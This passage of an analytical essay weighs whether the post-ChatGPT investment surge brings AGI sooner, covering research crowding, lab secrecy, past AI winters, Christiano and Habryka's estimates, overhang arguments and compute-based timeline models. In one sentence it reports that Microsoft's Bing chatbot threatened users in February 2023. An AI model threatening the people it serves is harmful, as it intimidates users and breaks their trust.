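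Mathematics provides evidence from outside Chollet's tests. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026. Alpöge guided the work, so the proof isn't a test of the model alone, but Claude had no finished solution to retrieve.

Chollet could reply that the systems doing so well are no longer the language models he criticised. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 by having agents write and test a small program for each puzzle. This resembles the program search Chollet recommended. The result may vindicate his theory of intelligence, but it weakens his claim about delay, because the boom paid for the language model that writes the programs and so made his preferred method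 work.

He offered no calculation for the five to ten years. He also told Patel that about a thousand times fewer people worked on AI in 2015 or 2016, and that progress was faster then because they explored more directions. Submissions to NeurIPS grew only about ninefold between 2014 and 2024, so an approach that attracted a tenth of the papers in 2024 would have had nearly as many as the whole conference had in 2014. Alternatives to language models can therefore lose most of their share of the field without losing researchers. They are probably at a greater disadvantage in getting compute and competing for the best-paid people.

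*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes one alternative, a small system that Case and Danger built without a neural network. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.53%, better than either system alone. That two people achieved this suggests there are still cheap gains to find outside the mainstream. But even the combined score is far below 91.25%, and the result gives no reason to think that symbolic methods would have reached AGI years sooner with more money.

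Studies have found some narrowing in AI research. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos, 2020) found that the diversity of topics in AI papers on arXiv had stagnated in recent years. Papers involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than academic ones, concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and compute, and had more influence. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Bernard Koch and colleagues, 2021) found that researchers working on the same task were increasingly testing their methods on the same few datasets. Both studies came out before ChatGPT, so they describe the surge that followed AlexNet. Neither shows that a wider spread of topics would have produced better systems.

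AI's history gives Chollet's argument its best support. In the early 1980s, companies and governments put most of their AI money into expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules. Neural networks, which later became the basis of deep learning, had few backers. But neural networks also needed faster chips and larger datasets, so more money in 1982 might not have sped up their development much.

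### Crowded fields

A field can also attract so many researchers that nobody can keep up with their papers. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They expected overloaded readers and reviewers to judge new work by its relation to papers they already knew. They also expected that if new ideas arrived too quickly, competition for attention would keep any of them from building a following.

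The citations matched these predictions. When a field published 1,000 papers in a year, the ranking of its 50 most-cited papers correlated only weakly with the next year's ranking (0.25). At 100,000 papers, the correlation was 0.74. In electrical engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published 100,000.

Chu and Evans also measured disruption. A paper scores as disruptive if the later papers that cite it tend not to cite the older work it drew on, which suggests it has replaced that work. They estimate that 49% of papers are disruptive when a field publishes 1,000 a year, but only 13% when it publishes 100,000. AI is one of the ten largest fields in their data.

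Fields usually grow as they mature, so age could explain part of the pattern. Chu and Evans acknowledge in their *Supplementary Information* that they cannot rule this out, although field size still had a significant effect after they allowed for the passage of time. Another problem is that disruption scores fall as reference lists get longer, as Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli argue in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2024). A later paper with more references is more likely to cite some of the same older work as the paper being scored, whether or not science has become less inventive.

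Citation patterns are also a poor measure of what AI systems can do. Thousands of papers cite the transformer because their authors use it. Models became far more capable over years when, by Chu and Evans's measures, the field would look stuck on old ideas. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a post on the physicist Stephen Hsu's blog, finds the theory "very plausible" in general but makes an exception for tools that a small lab can easily check, such as deep learning and the gene-editing method CRISPR. A training method that gives better results on the same chips can win researchers over without years of citations.

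Peer review has not obviously become less reliable as AI has grown. In 2014 the NeurIPS organisers had two separate committees judge a tenth of the submissions, and the committees disagreed about whether to accept 26% of them. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021, when there were more than five times as many submissions, and the committees disagreed on 23%. Both times, whether a borderline paper was accepted depended largely on chance. The experiments predate the 2026 jump in submissions, though, so reviewing may have worsened since.

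Reviewing papers takes a substantial but bearable amount of time. If each of the 40,458 papers for ICLR 2027 gets three reviews and each review takes four hours, reviewers will spend about 240 working years on one conference. That is less than two hours for each of the roughly 309,000 people who posted computer science papers on arXiv in 2025. The burden is heavier for the experienced researchers who can judge unusual work.

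Good methods can also spread after reviewers reject them. ICLR's reviewers rejected the 2013 paper on word2vec, a way of representing words as lists of numbers, but the method still became one of the most widely used in language processing. Frontier labs rely on peer review even less, because they can test ideas on their own models. Crowding probably slows academic AI research more than it delays AGI.

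### Secrecy

Chollet's other reason, reduced publication, is easier to confirm. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Knoop complained to Patel that Google's Gemini paper was just as uninformative about how the model handled long texts. He called this secrecy a bet that individual labs would make the next breakthrough without the open research that had produced the transformer.

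The surge of interest in ChatGPT probably hastened Google's move to restrict publication of its AI research. OpenAI had built ChatGPT on the transformer, which Google had published. In February 2023, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the company would share papers only after turning the work into products, according to the Washington Post. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months.

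Labs have become less open in other ways too. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their models, including the data and compute they use. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of the questions also changed.

One of the better estimates of how much closed research slows later work comes from genetics. The company Celera sequenced many human genes before the public Human Genome Project did, and for up to two years it restricted how others could use its data. Heidi Williams's *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013) found that these genes had 20% to 30% less later research and product development than comparable genes. The slowdown may be smaller in AI, because AI companies have more money and stronger reasons to rediscover what a competitor knows, or it may be larger, because Celera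 at least sold access to its data.

The research production function gives a rough upper limit on how long secrecy could delay AGI. Suppose three equally large labs share everything and never duplicate one another's work, so that each benefits from three times its own research effort. If they stop sharing, each benefits from only a third as much effort as before. With research effort growing 3.5-fold a year, a lab needs about ten and a half months to make up the difference, so secrecy would delay AGI by that much. In practice, labs that share their work still duplicate some of it, and labs that don't share can catch up through hiring or rediscovery, as DeepSeek did within four months. The actual delay is therefore probably months, far less than five to ten years.

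Secrecy also makes some of the research possible, because investors pay for experiments partly in the expectation that the lab will profit from the results before its competitors can copy them. If that expectation tripled the effort at each of the three labs, it would make up for the whole loss from not sharing. Anthropic now spends more than 20 times as much on compute in a quarter as it did in all of 2023, which it could hardly have done if it had given its methods away. For the frontier labs, the gain from extra investment is probably larger than the loss from secrecy, but academics bear the loss without getting the investment.

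### What happened after earlier booms

AI has been through two long slumps in funding and interest, known as AI winters. The first was especially severe in Britain. In 1973 the Science Research Council published a report on the field by the applied mathematician James Lighthill. He concluded that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and that methods that worked on small problems failed on realistic ones because the number of possibilities grew too fast. Funding collapsed, and AI research survived at only a few British universities. Geoffrey Hinton, who got his doctorate from Edinburgh in 1978, struggled to find funding in Britain and left for the United States.

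Enthusiasm came back with expert systems. By 1986, one that checked customers' orders was saving the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment an estimated $40 million a year, and companies worldwide were already spending more than $1 billion a year on AI. Japan's government began the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that could reason and hold conversations, and spent more than ¥50 billion (about $400 million) on it over the next decade. Britain responded with the £350 million Alvey programme, only ten years after Lighthill's report, and the United States with its Strategic Computing Initiative.

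The expert systems were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their rules didn't cover. The market for Lisp machines, computers built for AI programs, was worth about half a billion dollars a year. It collapsed within months in 1987 because ordinary workstations had become as fast and cost less. Jack Schwartz, who took over the Pentagon's main computing research office that year, considered expert systems little more than clever programming and cut AI funding sharply. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without a commercial success.

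Most of the researchers stayed in computing. Japanese companies had lent staff to the Fifth Generation project and took them back afterwards. In the United States and Europe, many researchers renamed their work "informatics" or "machine learning" to avoid the embarrassment attached to AI. Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio kept working on neural networks with modest support, and in 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM, which became the standard network for language before the transformer. The winters reduced research and may have delayed some discoveries, but the research that later mattered most continued.

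Chips also kept improving through both winters because people bought computers for other purposes. In 2012, researchers trained AlexNet on graphics cards designed for video games. But AI companies now pay for much of the development of leading chips, so a crash in AI spending in 2026 would probably slow hardware as well as research.

### The doubling of the biomedical research budget

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) shows what can happen to a field when funding rises quickly and then stops growing. *Be Careful What You Wish For* (2008), an essay by the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the case. The NIH budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, a 66% increase after adjusting for the rising cost of research. Congress and the Bush administration then almost froze it. By 2007, after the same adjustment,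 the budget was 10.9% below its peak.

A field can run short of jobs even if its funding never falls. Suppose it has 1,000 researchers and 5% of them leave each year, which creates 50 openings a year. New money then adds 100 jobs a year for five years. In the fifth year the field has 170 openings, 100 of them new and 70 to replace people who leave. When the money stops growing, the field has 1,500 researchers and only 75 openings a year. Students who started training during the boom then find at most half as many openings as there were when they started.

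The biomedical case was worse because the budget also shrank in real terms. The NIH cut the number of new grants by 20% between 2003 and 2006, while applications continued to rise. By 2007 successful researchers were writing about two proposals for every grant they received. The agency also cut the number of principal investigators, the scientists who run research groups, in its own laboratories by 9%. Young researchers suffered most because established scientists had an advantage in winning the remaining grants. Freeman and Van Reenen also warn that scientists who fear losing their funding may avoid big questions and choose fashionable topics they can finish.

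They found no sign of a large increase in output. The number of American biomedical papers grew steadily after 1999, as it had before, and the field's share of the country's scientific articles did not rise. Freeman and Van Reenen say it is hard to know whether spreading the same money over more years would have achieved more, though they think the data fit the idea that it would have. Paper counts also miss some of the benefit. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues estimated in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019) that every $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.7 additional patents by companies.

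The comparison with AI in 2026 is closest for students and junior staff, who make long commitments based on a boom that may not last. Their employers have also promised to buy compute for many years, and some already show signs of financial strain. But most biomedical researchers depended on a single government agency, while AI researchers can work for many companies, including ordinary software firms. If AI agents lead labs to hire fewer newcomers during this boom, there will also be fewer to lay off when it ends.

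AI's finances also differ from those of the 1980s. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had annualised revenue of $105 billion in August 2026, about 100 times what companies worldwide spent on AI each year in the mid-1980s. Expert systems sold largely on expectations, but today's customers already use the models, and many would keep paying for them if investors lost interest. A crash could still be severe because the labs' spending has grown along with their revenue, but research would probably shrink to what customer revenue can support rather than almost stop.

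### Political reaction

Public attention attracts opponents as well as investors. The March 2023 letter calling for a pause received more than 30,000 signatures, but no leading lab paused. In 2026 some calls to slow down came from inside the labs, through the "pacing the frontier" petition and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

Companies have adjusted their political positions in response. Curi reports that OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill to require independent audits. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company. Executives had also come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to influence it. Transparency and audit rules add work before a release but do not limit how much compute a lab may use for research, so they will probably have little effect on the pace of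 progress.

Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer at Berkeley and the French institute Inria, told Cerf (2026) in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* that talk of superintelligence becomes "very, very harmful" for technological development when it dominates public debate. He did not estimate the harm. Fear of superintelligence could discourage students and investors, though it also helped motivate OpenAI's founders.

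Opposition to data centres slows research more directly. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local campaigns, found that opponents had blocked or delayed $64 billion of American projects between May 2024 and March 2025. Some of the developers will have built elsewhere, so only part of the planned computing power was lost.

There is little sign so far that the reaction has slowed the labs. METR finished its work at Anthropic several weeks after Coxon's resignation and still found that progress had sped up. New laws and cancelled data centres take longer to have an effect, so any slowdown they cause may not appear until 2027 or later.

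## How much sooner one release brings AGI

Very few people have tried to estimate how much sooner a particular release will bring AGI. Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka did so for ChatGPT in early 2023, in the comments on Christiano's post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Christiano's final estimate was 1 to 4 weeks, and Habryka's was 8 to 16 weeks. Neither used a formal model, and both presented their numbers as guesses.

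### From dollars to weeks

Habryka claimed that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. Christiano at first took this to mean investment in OpenAI and thought the figure was far too high, since investors were also paying for OpenAI's programming model Codex, its image generator DALL-E and the upcoming GPT-4. Habryka had meant investment across the whole industry, and expected much of the increase to be within Google.

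When Christiano asked about the total, Habryka guessed that AI investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion. About $100 billion of this would go to start-ups and other new organisations, and companies such as Google and Microsoft would spend the rest internally. He thought the total could vary by about 50% from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. By these estimates, product success accounted for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation, and ChatGPT's $10 billion was 8% to 20% of that amount.

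Another commenter thought these totals were inflated. A company that spent $50 billion on AI, paid salaries of $300,000 and bought $2 of equipment for every $1 of pay would need about 55,000 people working on AI, and the big technology companies had only 100,000 to 200,000 employees each. The commenter guessed that these companies would spend about $50 billion combined. A smaller total would make $10 billion a larger share, but Habryka had partly justified the $10 billion as a share of the total, so that figure would probably have to shrink too.

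Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had raised total investment by 2% to 5%. He guessed that this increase would bring AGI one to two weeks sooner, or less than a week sooner if the increase lasted only a year. His final estimate, which also included the release's effects other than investment, was one to four weeks.

Habryka agreed with Christiano about the percentage, but thought much of the money would go directly toward AGI and so would speed it up three to five times as much as the average dollar of AI investment. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks, which accounts for most of the difference between their estimates. The multiplier is plausible for money that reached frontier labs, because most AI spending doesn't go directly toward AGI. It is less plausible for Google's response, which moved many people from other work to products.

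The rest of Habryka's estimate came from a small chance that ChatGPT had changed competition between the companies enormously, and from an expectation that the first extra money would attract more. A one-in-ten chance that AGI comes a year sooner, for example, adds about five weeks to the expected acceleration, so someone could accept Habryka's average and still think the most likely effect was much smaller.

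A later comment, apparently also by Habryka, raised the estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50% after UBS reported 100 million monthly users. The comment did not specify whether the increase applied to the estimate in dollars or the one in weeks.

### Replaceability

Christiano's main objection was that Habryka had underestimated replaceability, the extent to which something would have happened anyway without a particular person, company or release. He thought GPT-4 would have shown investors what language models could do if ChatGPT had not.

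GPT-4 came out just under 15 weeks after ChatGPT. The top of Habryka's range is therefore right only if GPT-4 had a weaker effect than ChatGPT, or if ChatGPT sped up GPT-4 and the products that followed.

Even if the whole surge started 15 weeks early, AGI would probably arrive less than 15 weeks sooner. Suppose that spending on AI compute was growing threefold a year before the surge and 4.5-fold a year afterwards. Starting the faster growth four months early leaves spending permanently about 14% higher than it would otherwise have been. By the calculation below, this brings AGI about five weeks sooner. The gain is less than four months because spending would have been growing threefold a year during those months anyway.

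Work that others would eventually have done can still have an effect by happening sooner. Christiano made this point in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, replying to a critic who argued that his work on training from human feedback had made no difference if others would have developed it anyway. He wrote that "doing things sooner matters a lot" and that most science and engineering has its effect this way. He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, bringing powerful AI forward by a few days.

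The two also disagreed about how easily another company could have made ChatGPT. Habryka noted that Anthropic was the only other lab working on capabilities that had set up training from human feedback, and he did not count it as independent because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano thought OpenAI's team would have found something equally good without the earlier safety research. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, one participant took it as evidence that simpler training could not produce a usable product. Others answered that Microsoft had trained it badly. Several thought that the free chat window explained most of the excitement and that any company with a good language model could have copied it.

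### Adding up the causes

Christiano had also objected that the credit claimed for separate causes would add up to more than the whole boom. He corrected himself in the same comment that gave his estimate in weeks, noting that independent causes partly cancel out, so their variances (the squares of their typical effects) add up rather than the effects themselves.

The correction makes Habryka's $10 billion figure easier to believe, because it leaves plenty of room for other large causes. If products typically move annual investment by $50 billion, a $10 billion effect is 20% of that movement but only 4% of the variance. If they typically move it by $125 billion, the effect accounts for less than 1% of the variance.

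But the causes of the AI boom were not independent. ChatGPT would not have existed without OpenAI or GPT-3. Another participant pointed out that the counterfactual effects of linked causes can add up to more than the total. If neither of two founders would have started a company without the other, each is responsible for the whole company, and their separate effects add up to twice its value. Estimates that add up to more than 100% are therefore not necessarily wrong, but they are not shares of one boom.

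### Checking the size of the effect

The research production function provides a rough check on the step from dollars to days. Suppose that all spending on AI research, including training runs, rises by 2% and stays 2% above its previous path. Training compute is then 2% higher. If the returns to research (k/b) are 1, algorithmic efficiency eventually becomes 2% higher as well, so effective compute is 1.02², or about 1.04, times what it would have been. With effective compute growing 16-fold a year, the time gained is

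365 × ln(1.02²) ÷ ln(16) ≈ 5 days

A 5% rise gives about 13 days. The same formula shows how large a lasting rise in research spending each estimate would need:

| Lasting rise in spending | AGI sooner by | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 days | Low end of the rise that Christiano accepted |
| 5% | 13 days | High end of the rise that Christiano accepted |
| 11% | 4 weeks | Christiano's highest estimate |
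| 24% | 8 weeks | Habryka's lowest estimate |
| 53% | 16 weeks | Habryka's highest estimate |

The formula also supports Christiano's lower figure for a temporary rise. If spending is 5% higher for one year and then returns to its old path, algorithms are nearly five days ahead at the end of that year. Two years later the lead is under half a day, because the extra discoveries are a small part of a total that has kept growing.

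The close match with Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks shows that his answer follows from ordinary assumptions about growth and returns. It is weak evidence that he was right, because he probably made similar assumptions himself.

The number of days depends heavily on how fast AI is improving when AGI arrives. If chip shortages had slowed the growth of effective compute to threefold a year by then, the same 2% to 5% would bring AGI 13 to 32 days sooner. If growth were faster, the gain would be fewer days.

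The calculation also assumes that most growth happens on a fixed schedule. But better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips, and AI systems now do some of the research. The more each advance funds or helps produce the next one, the more of an early lead remains. A lab that gets everything a week early may still be a week ahead years later.

The formula omits several other effects. Competition can make labs release models sooner or spend less time testing them, and some newcomers will have ideas that nobody else would have had. Other effects slow progress, since higher chip prices absorb part of the money and public attention brings regulation and opposition to data centres. The formula also assumes that AGI arrives at a fixed level of effective compute, but nobody knows whether it does.

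### The overhang argument

An early release may also slow later progress by reducing the overhang, which is the gap between what existing chips, data and methods would allow and what anyone has built. If companies hold back a model, investors go on underestimating AI while chips keep improving. When investors learn what AI can do, they can increase spending very quickly, and the sudden jump in progress makes up part of the delay.

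Christiano used this argument to defend his own research. He thought it much safer for the training runs that produce transformative AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because there is less room to scale up quickly from $10 billion. He also expected most useful safety research to happen once researchers had systems close to being dangerous, so a delay in 2023 would add time when they could make less progress on safety. He thought these effects together would cancel most of the benefit of slowing down.

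Altman made a related case in February 2023, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wanted society to adapt to a series of gradually stronger systems instead of meeting AGI all at once. He added, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, that if AGI came soon, the takeoff from the first AGI to far more powerful successors would probably be slower because there would be "less of a compute overhang".

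Readers in that discussion disagreed about what Altman meant. One objected that if AGI comes soon, companies will have spent far less on compute than they could, so the overhang will be large. Another thought he was comparing steady work with a long pause, such as ten years without AGI research, after which chips might be so much better that a small group could build AGI on a modest cluster. The second reading makes more sense, but it is an argument against stopping and restarting, not against working more slowly.

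Others doubted that the argument had guided OpenAI's decisions. Altman later tried to raise money for chip manufacturing, which would increase the supply of compute he had described as a danger. In its report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave the risk of acceleration as one reason for spending months on safety work before the launch. Another reader agreed that short timelines might help companies coordinate, but thought ChatGPT had shortened timelines while making coordination harder.

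Scott Alexander's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023) reconstructs an algorithmic version of the argument. If researchers find the easy improvements to algorithms now, further progress will depend on huge purchases of chips, which are slow and hard to hide. Otherwise, a future AI could find those improvements and become much more capable on the computers it already has.

Alexander doubts that losing time now is worth the time that might be gained later, because the loss is certain and the gain depends on companies and governments behaving well under pressure. The safety researchers he had spoken to already had plenty to study in existing models. He also points out that a gradual approach would mean waiting for society to adapt to each system before releasing the next. OpenAI instead released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch Bing's chatbot in February and was about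 to announce GPT-4.

The argument is also weak because it depends on chips continuing to improve while AI companies hold back. AI companies now pay for much of that improvement, so a quieter AI industry would have left fewer chips available for a later jump. The surge after ChatGPT led to much of the compute that labs have used since.

### Why Anthropic held Claude back

Anthropic had a chance to start the surge itself. According to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic generally did not publish capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress, and it tried to be careful about demonstrating what its best models could do. By March 2023 it had begun to release Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

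The reasoning depends on how replaceable the release is. A release can start a race by showing the public something new, but it adds less if it only matches existing products. Anthropic also needed models near the frontier because it believed some safety problems and methods would appear only in large systems. It acknowledged that research meant to improve safety could bring dangerous technology sooner.

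A skeptical commenter in *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, an online discussion of the statement, had heard from an employee that Anthropic wanted to stay near the front without leading, yet Claude seemed better than any publicly available model when it came out. The commenter also feared that Anthropic and OpenAI, both founded with safety in mind, were speeding each other up.

Anthropic's restraint probably delayed the surge by some months at most, and only if a chatbot from a little-known company would have attracted as much attention as ChatGPT did. It could not prevent another lab from releasing a chatbot. Anthropic had a similar chatbot months before ChatGPT came out, which supports Christiano's view that the public would soon have found out what language models could do. This is weaker evidence than a chatbot from an unrelated company would be, because Anthropic and OpenAI had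 overlapping staff.

### What has happened since 2023

Investment in 2023 is fairly consistent with Habryka's figure of $10 billion. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2024* found that private investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold that year to $25.2 billion, while private investment in AI as a whole fell to about $96 billion. Investment shifted towards the kind of AI that frontier labs build, as Habryka had expected. But the increase includes deals that began before ChatGPT, and Microsoft had been preparing its $10 billion investment since April 2022.

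Spending has since grown far beyond the original figure. Four technology companies are on course to spend nearly $700 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. If ChatGPT caused even a twentieth of that, its effect in one year would be $35 billion. But spending may also have grown because the models became good enough for customers to pay for them. If spending depends on what models can do, most of it would have come without ChatGPT, perhaps a little later.

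GPT-4's success doesn't settle the question of replaceability either. It impressed people, as Christiano had predicted, but investors and journalists were already paying attention because of ChatGPT. Nobody can observe how they would have reacted to GPT-4 if ChatGPT hadn't come first.

Google and OpenAI have each declared an emergency over the other's products, and this intense competition makes the rare large effects Habryka described somewhat more plausible than they seemed in early 2023. But Microsoft had already invested in OpenAI in 2019 because it was worried about Google's progress, so the companies were likely to compete hard whichever chatbot came first. A few weeks is therefore still the better-supported estimate of ChatGPT's effect. Habryka's estimate of eight to 16 weeks is possible, but only if ChatGPT changed the companies' behaviour in ways that GPT-4 would not have done a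 few months later.

The potential for sudden gains also survived two years of heavy spending. From late 2024, labs got large improvements by giving language models more reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek reproduced the approach within months at modest cost. Some of the overhang in methods had evidently remained. The overhang might have been larger without ChatGPT, as Christiano and Altman would expect, but this can't be tested. Their argument also relied on companies being willing to slow down when AI became more dangerous. OpenAI says in *AI progress and recommendations* that safety research could help determine whether the whole field should slow down as AI approaches the ability to improve itself. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast by autumn 2026 suggests that this slowdown had not begun.

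## What surges in funding and hiring mean for timeline forecasts

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over when AGI or another stated capability will arrive. Many forecasts start from a chart of recent progress. A forecaster draws a line through the time horizons of the past few years and extends it to the date when AI will be able to do a month of skilled work. Moving that date earlier because of another huge funding round is usually a mistake, because the line already includes the effect of previous rounds.

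OpenAI's compute grew nearly fourfold a year from 2022 to 2025, and its staff more than doubled each year. The improvement in its models over that period already reflects this growth. If new funding pays for another fourfold increase in compute, progress should continue at the same rate. Forecasters have reason to expect an earlier date for AGI only if these inputs grow faster than before. Moving the date forward because of the usual growth would count that growth twice.

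Extending the trend line also assumes that compute and staff will keep multiplying, which can cause a much larger error than counting a surge twice. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI needs a million times as much effective compute as today's models. If effective compute grows 16-fold a year, that takes five years. Counting a surge twice, by adding an extra 25% to the speed of progress, would bring the forecast date forward by one year. But if training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew only 1.5-fold a year, AGI would take 17 years.

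### How forecasting models treat investment

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and when someone would be able and willing to pay for it. Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would then double roughly every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. The median forecast for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution was 2050.

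Cotra's projection of spending on single training runs was about right or slightly too high, since Bengio and colleagues estimate that a current frontier run costs about $500 million. Total spending on research and development compute was far higher than spending on single runs, at about $9 billion for OpenAI alone in 2025. The projection also fixed spending in advance, regardless of how capable AI became. In 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, Cotra moved the median forecast to 2040, partly because early successes might attract more investment.

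Tom Davidson's 2023 model assumes that once AI can do a modest share of valuable work, companies and governments notice, and spending grows faster. With Davidson's settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), compute and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson had expected, and with newer data the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Investors did respond much as the model describes. Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023 and then grew by about 70% a year. But OpenAI's annualised revenue was only about $2 billion at the time of the surge, so investors were responding more to what they thought AI would do than to work it was already doing.

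*GATE* models a loop in which economic growth funds AI investment, the investment buys compute, and the compute automates more work, which raises growth again. The model assumes that a planner chooses the investment that gives people the most consumption over time. Because it leaves out panic and hype, its results describe how much investment would be worthwhile and can't predict a surge or a crash. With its median settings, *GATE* projects AGI in 2034.

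The AI Futures Project's model, published in December 2025, corrects for the problem with trend lines. It converts METR's trend over time into a relationship between effective compute and time horizon, and projects the leading lab's compute and staff separately, so slower investment delays each milestone. The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a lab would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

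*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* compares the new model with the group's previous one. Projecting slower growth in compute and staff added about a year to the forecast for automated coding, and treating compute for experiments as a separate input added another year. Many of the model's other settings are guesses, so these figures are a rough guide to how much the inputs matter.

A second calculation gives a similar result. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with AI 2027, a scenario their group had published in April 2025, and found that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in training compute and staff, the takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and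 mid-2030. The expected end of the surge therefore delayed the forecast by roughly six months to a year.

### If compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues made compute growth the centre of their forecast. They assume that a model's time horizon depends only on its effective compute. Let e be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Then

growth of time horizon = e × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

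They also assume that experiments drive algorithmic progress. In the research production function, the growth of algorithmic efficiency then settles at k/b times the growth of research compute. If training compute and research compute both grow at the rate g, the two equations combine into

growth of time horizon = e × (1 + k/b) × g

If e, k and b stay constant, halving g halves the growth of the time horizon. The main evidence that e is constant is that compute and time horizon both grew at steady rates for years, which would be a coincidence if e had been changing.

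The test on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 directly estimated e at about 0.45, which means that doubling training compute raises the time horizon by about 37%. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within them. Meta trained its Llama models on the same data regardless of their size, which wastes some of the compute in the largest ones, and adjusting for this kind of inefficiency raised the figure to 95%. The measurements are imperfect because Whitfill and colleagues inferred Qwen's time horizons from other benchmarks and measured Llama's less carefully than METR normally does.

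The result fits OpenAI's history fairly well. If k/b is about 0.95, as Ho and Whitfill estimated, then under the formula the time horizon grows about 0.9 times as fast as compute on a logarithmic scale. The historical lines for time horizon and compute are nearly parallel.

Adding human researchers changes little. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that if compute growth halved while OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, time-horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. Their weights on labour and compute appear to be swapped, and correcting them gives about 47%.

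The forecast is based on OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as The Information reported them in September 2025, and on the assumption that growth then continues at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. AI succeeds at half of one-month tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as a simple extension of the trend suggests. It succeeds at 80% of them seven years later than the trend suggests.

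The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. Suppose growth halves at the start of 2028, so that the remaining progress takes twice as long. A milestone due at the start of 2029 then slips by one year to 2030, while one due at the start of 2032 slips by four years to 2036. A slowdown in investment can therefore leave near-term forecasts almost unchanged and still delay AGI by many years.

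The delays could be even longer. Time horizons in the Llama and Qwen data levelled off slightly at the top, and when Whitfill and colleagues made the benefit of extra compute decline to match, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% success rose from two years to seven. Such a large change from a slight levelling-off in two model families shows how uncertain the long-range dates are.

Because the forecast assumes that only compute limits research, it rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues state that their model applies only until such an acceleration begins.

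Evidence from 2026 casts serious doubt on this assumption. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Anthropic's research compute rose to roughly 1.4 times its earlier trend, but by the formula above, that increase over a year would make progress only about 12% faster. If training compute had also risen above its trend by the same proportion, the gain would still be only about 24%. AI labour therefore probably matters much more than the model implies, although better training data or new methods could explain some of the difference.

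The evidence comes from one company over about a year, and a shortage of chips may still limit research later. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration, but one would arise if agents produced more ideas than a lab could test. The agents also run on chips. Slower compute growth would therefore still slow progress, even if halving that growth no longer halves the rate of progress.

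### Why 2030 matters

Some forecasters argue that AGI will probably arrive by about 2030 or else take much longer, because recent progress has depended on inputs that multiply every year and can't keep doing so for long. Each generation of models has cost roughly ten times as much to train as the last. A large technology company can afford a $10 billion training run, but two more generations at the same rate would bring the cost to $1 trillion. Electricity, chip factories and the supply of researchers have limits too. If the research workforce doubled every two years, for example, the field would need 32 times as many researchers after a decade.

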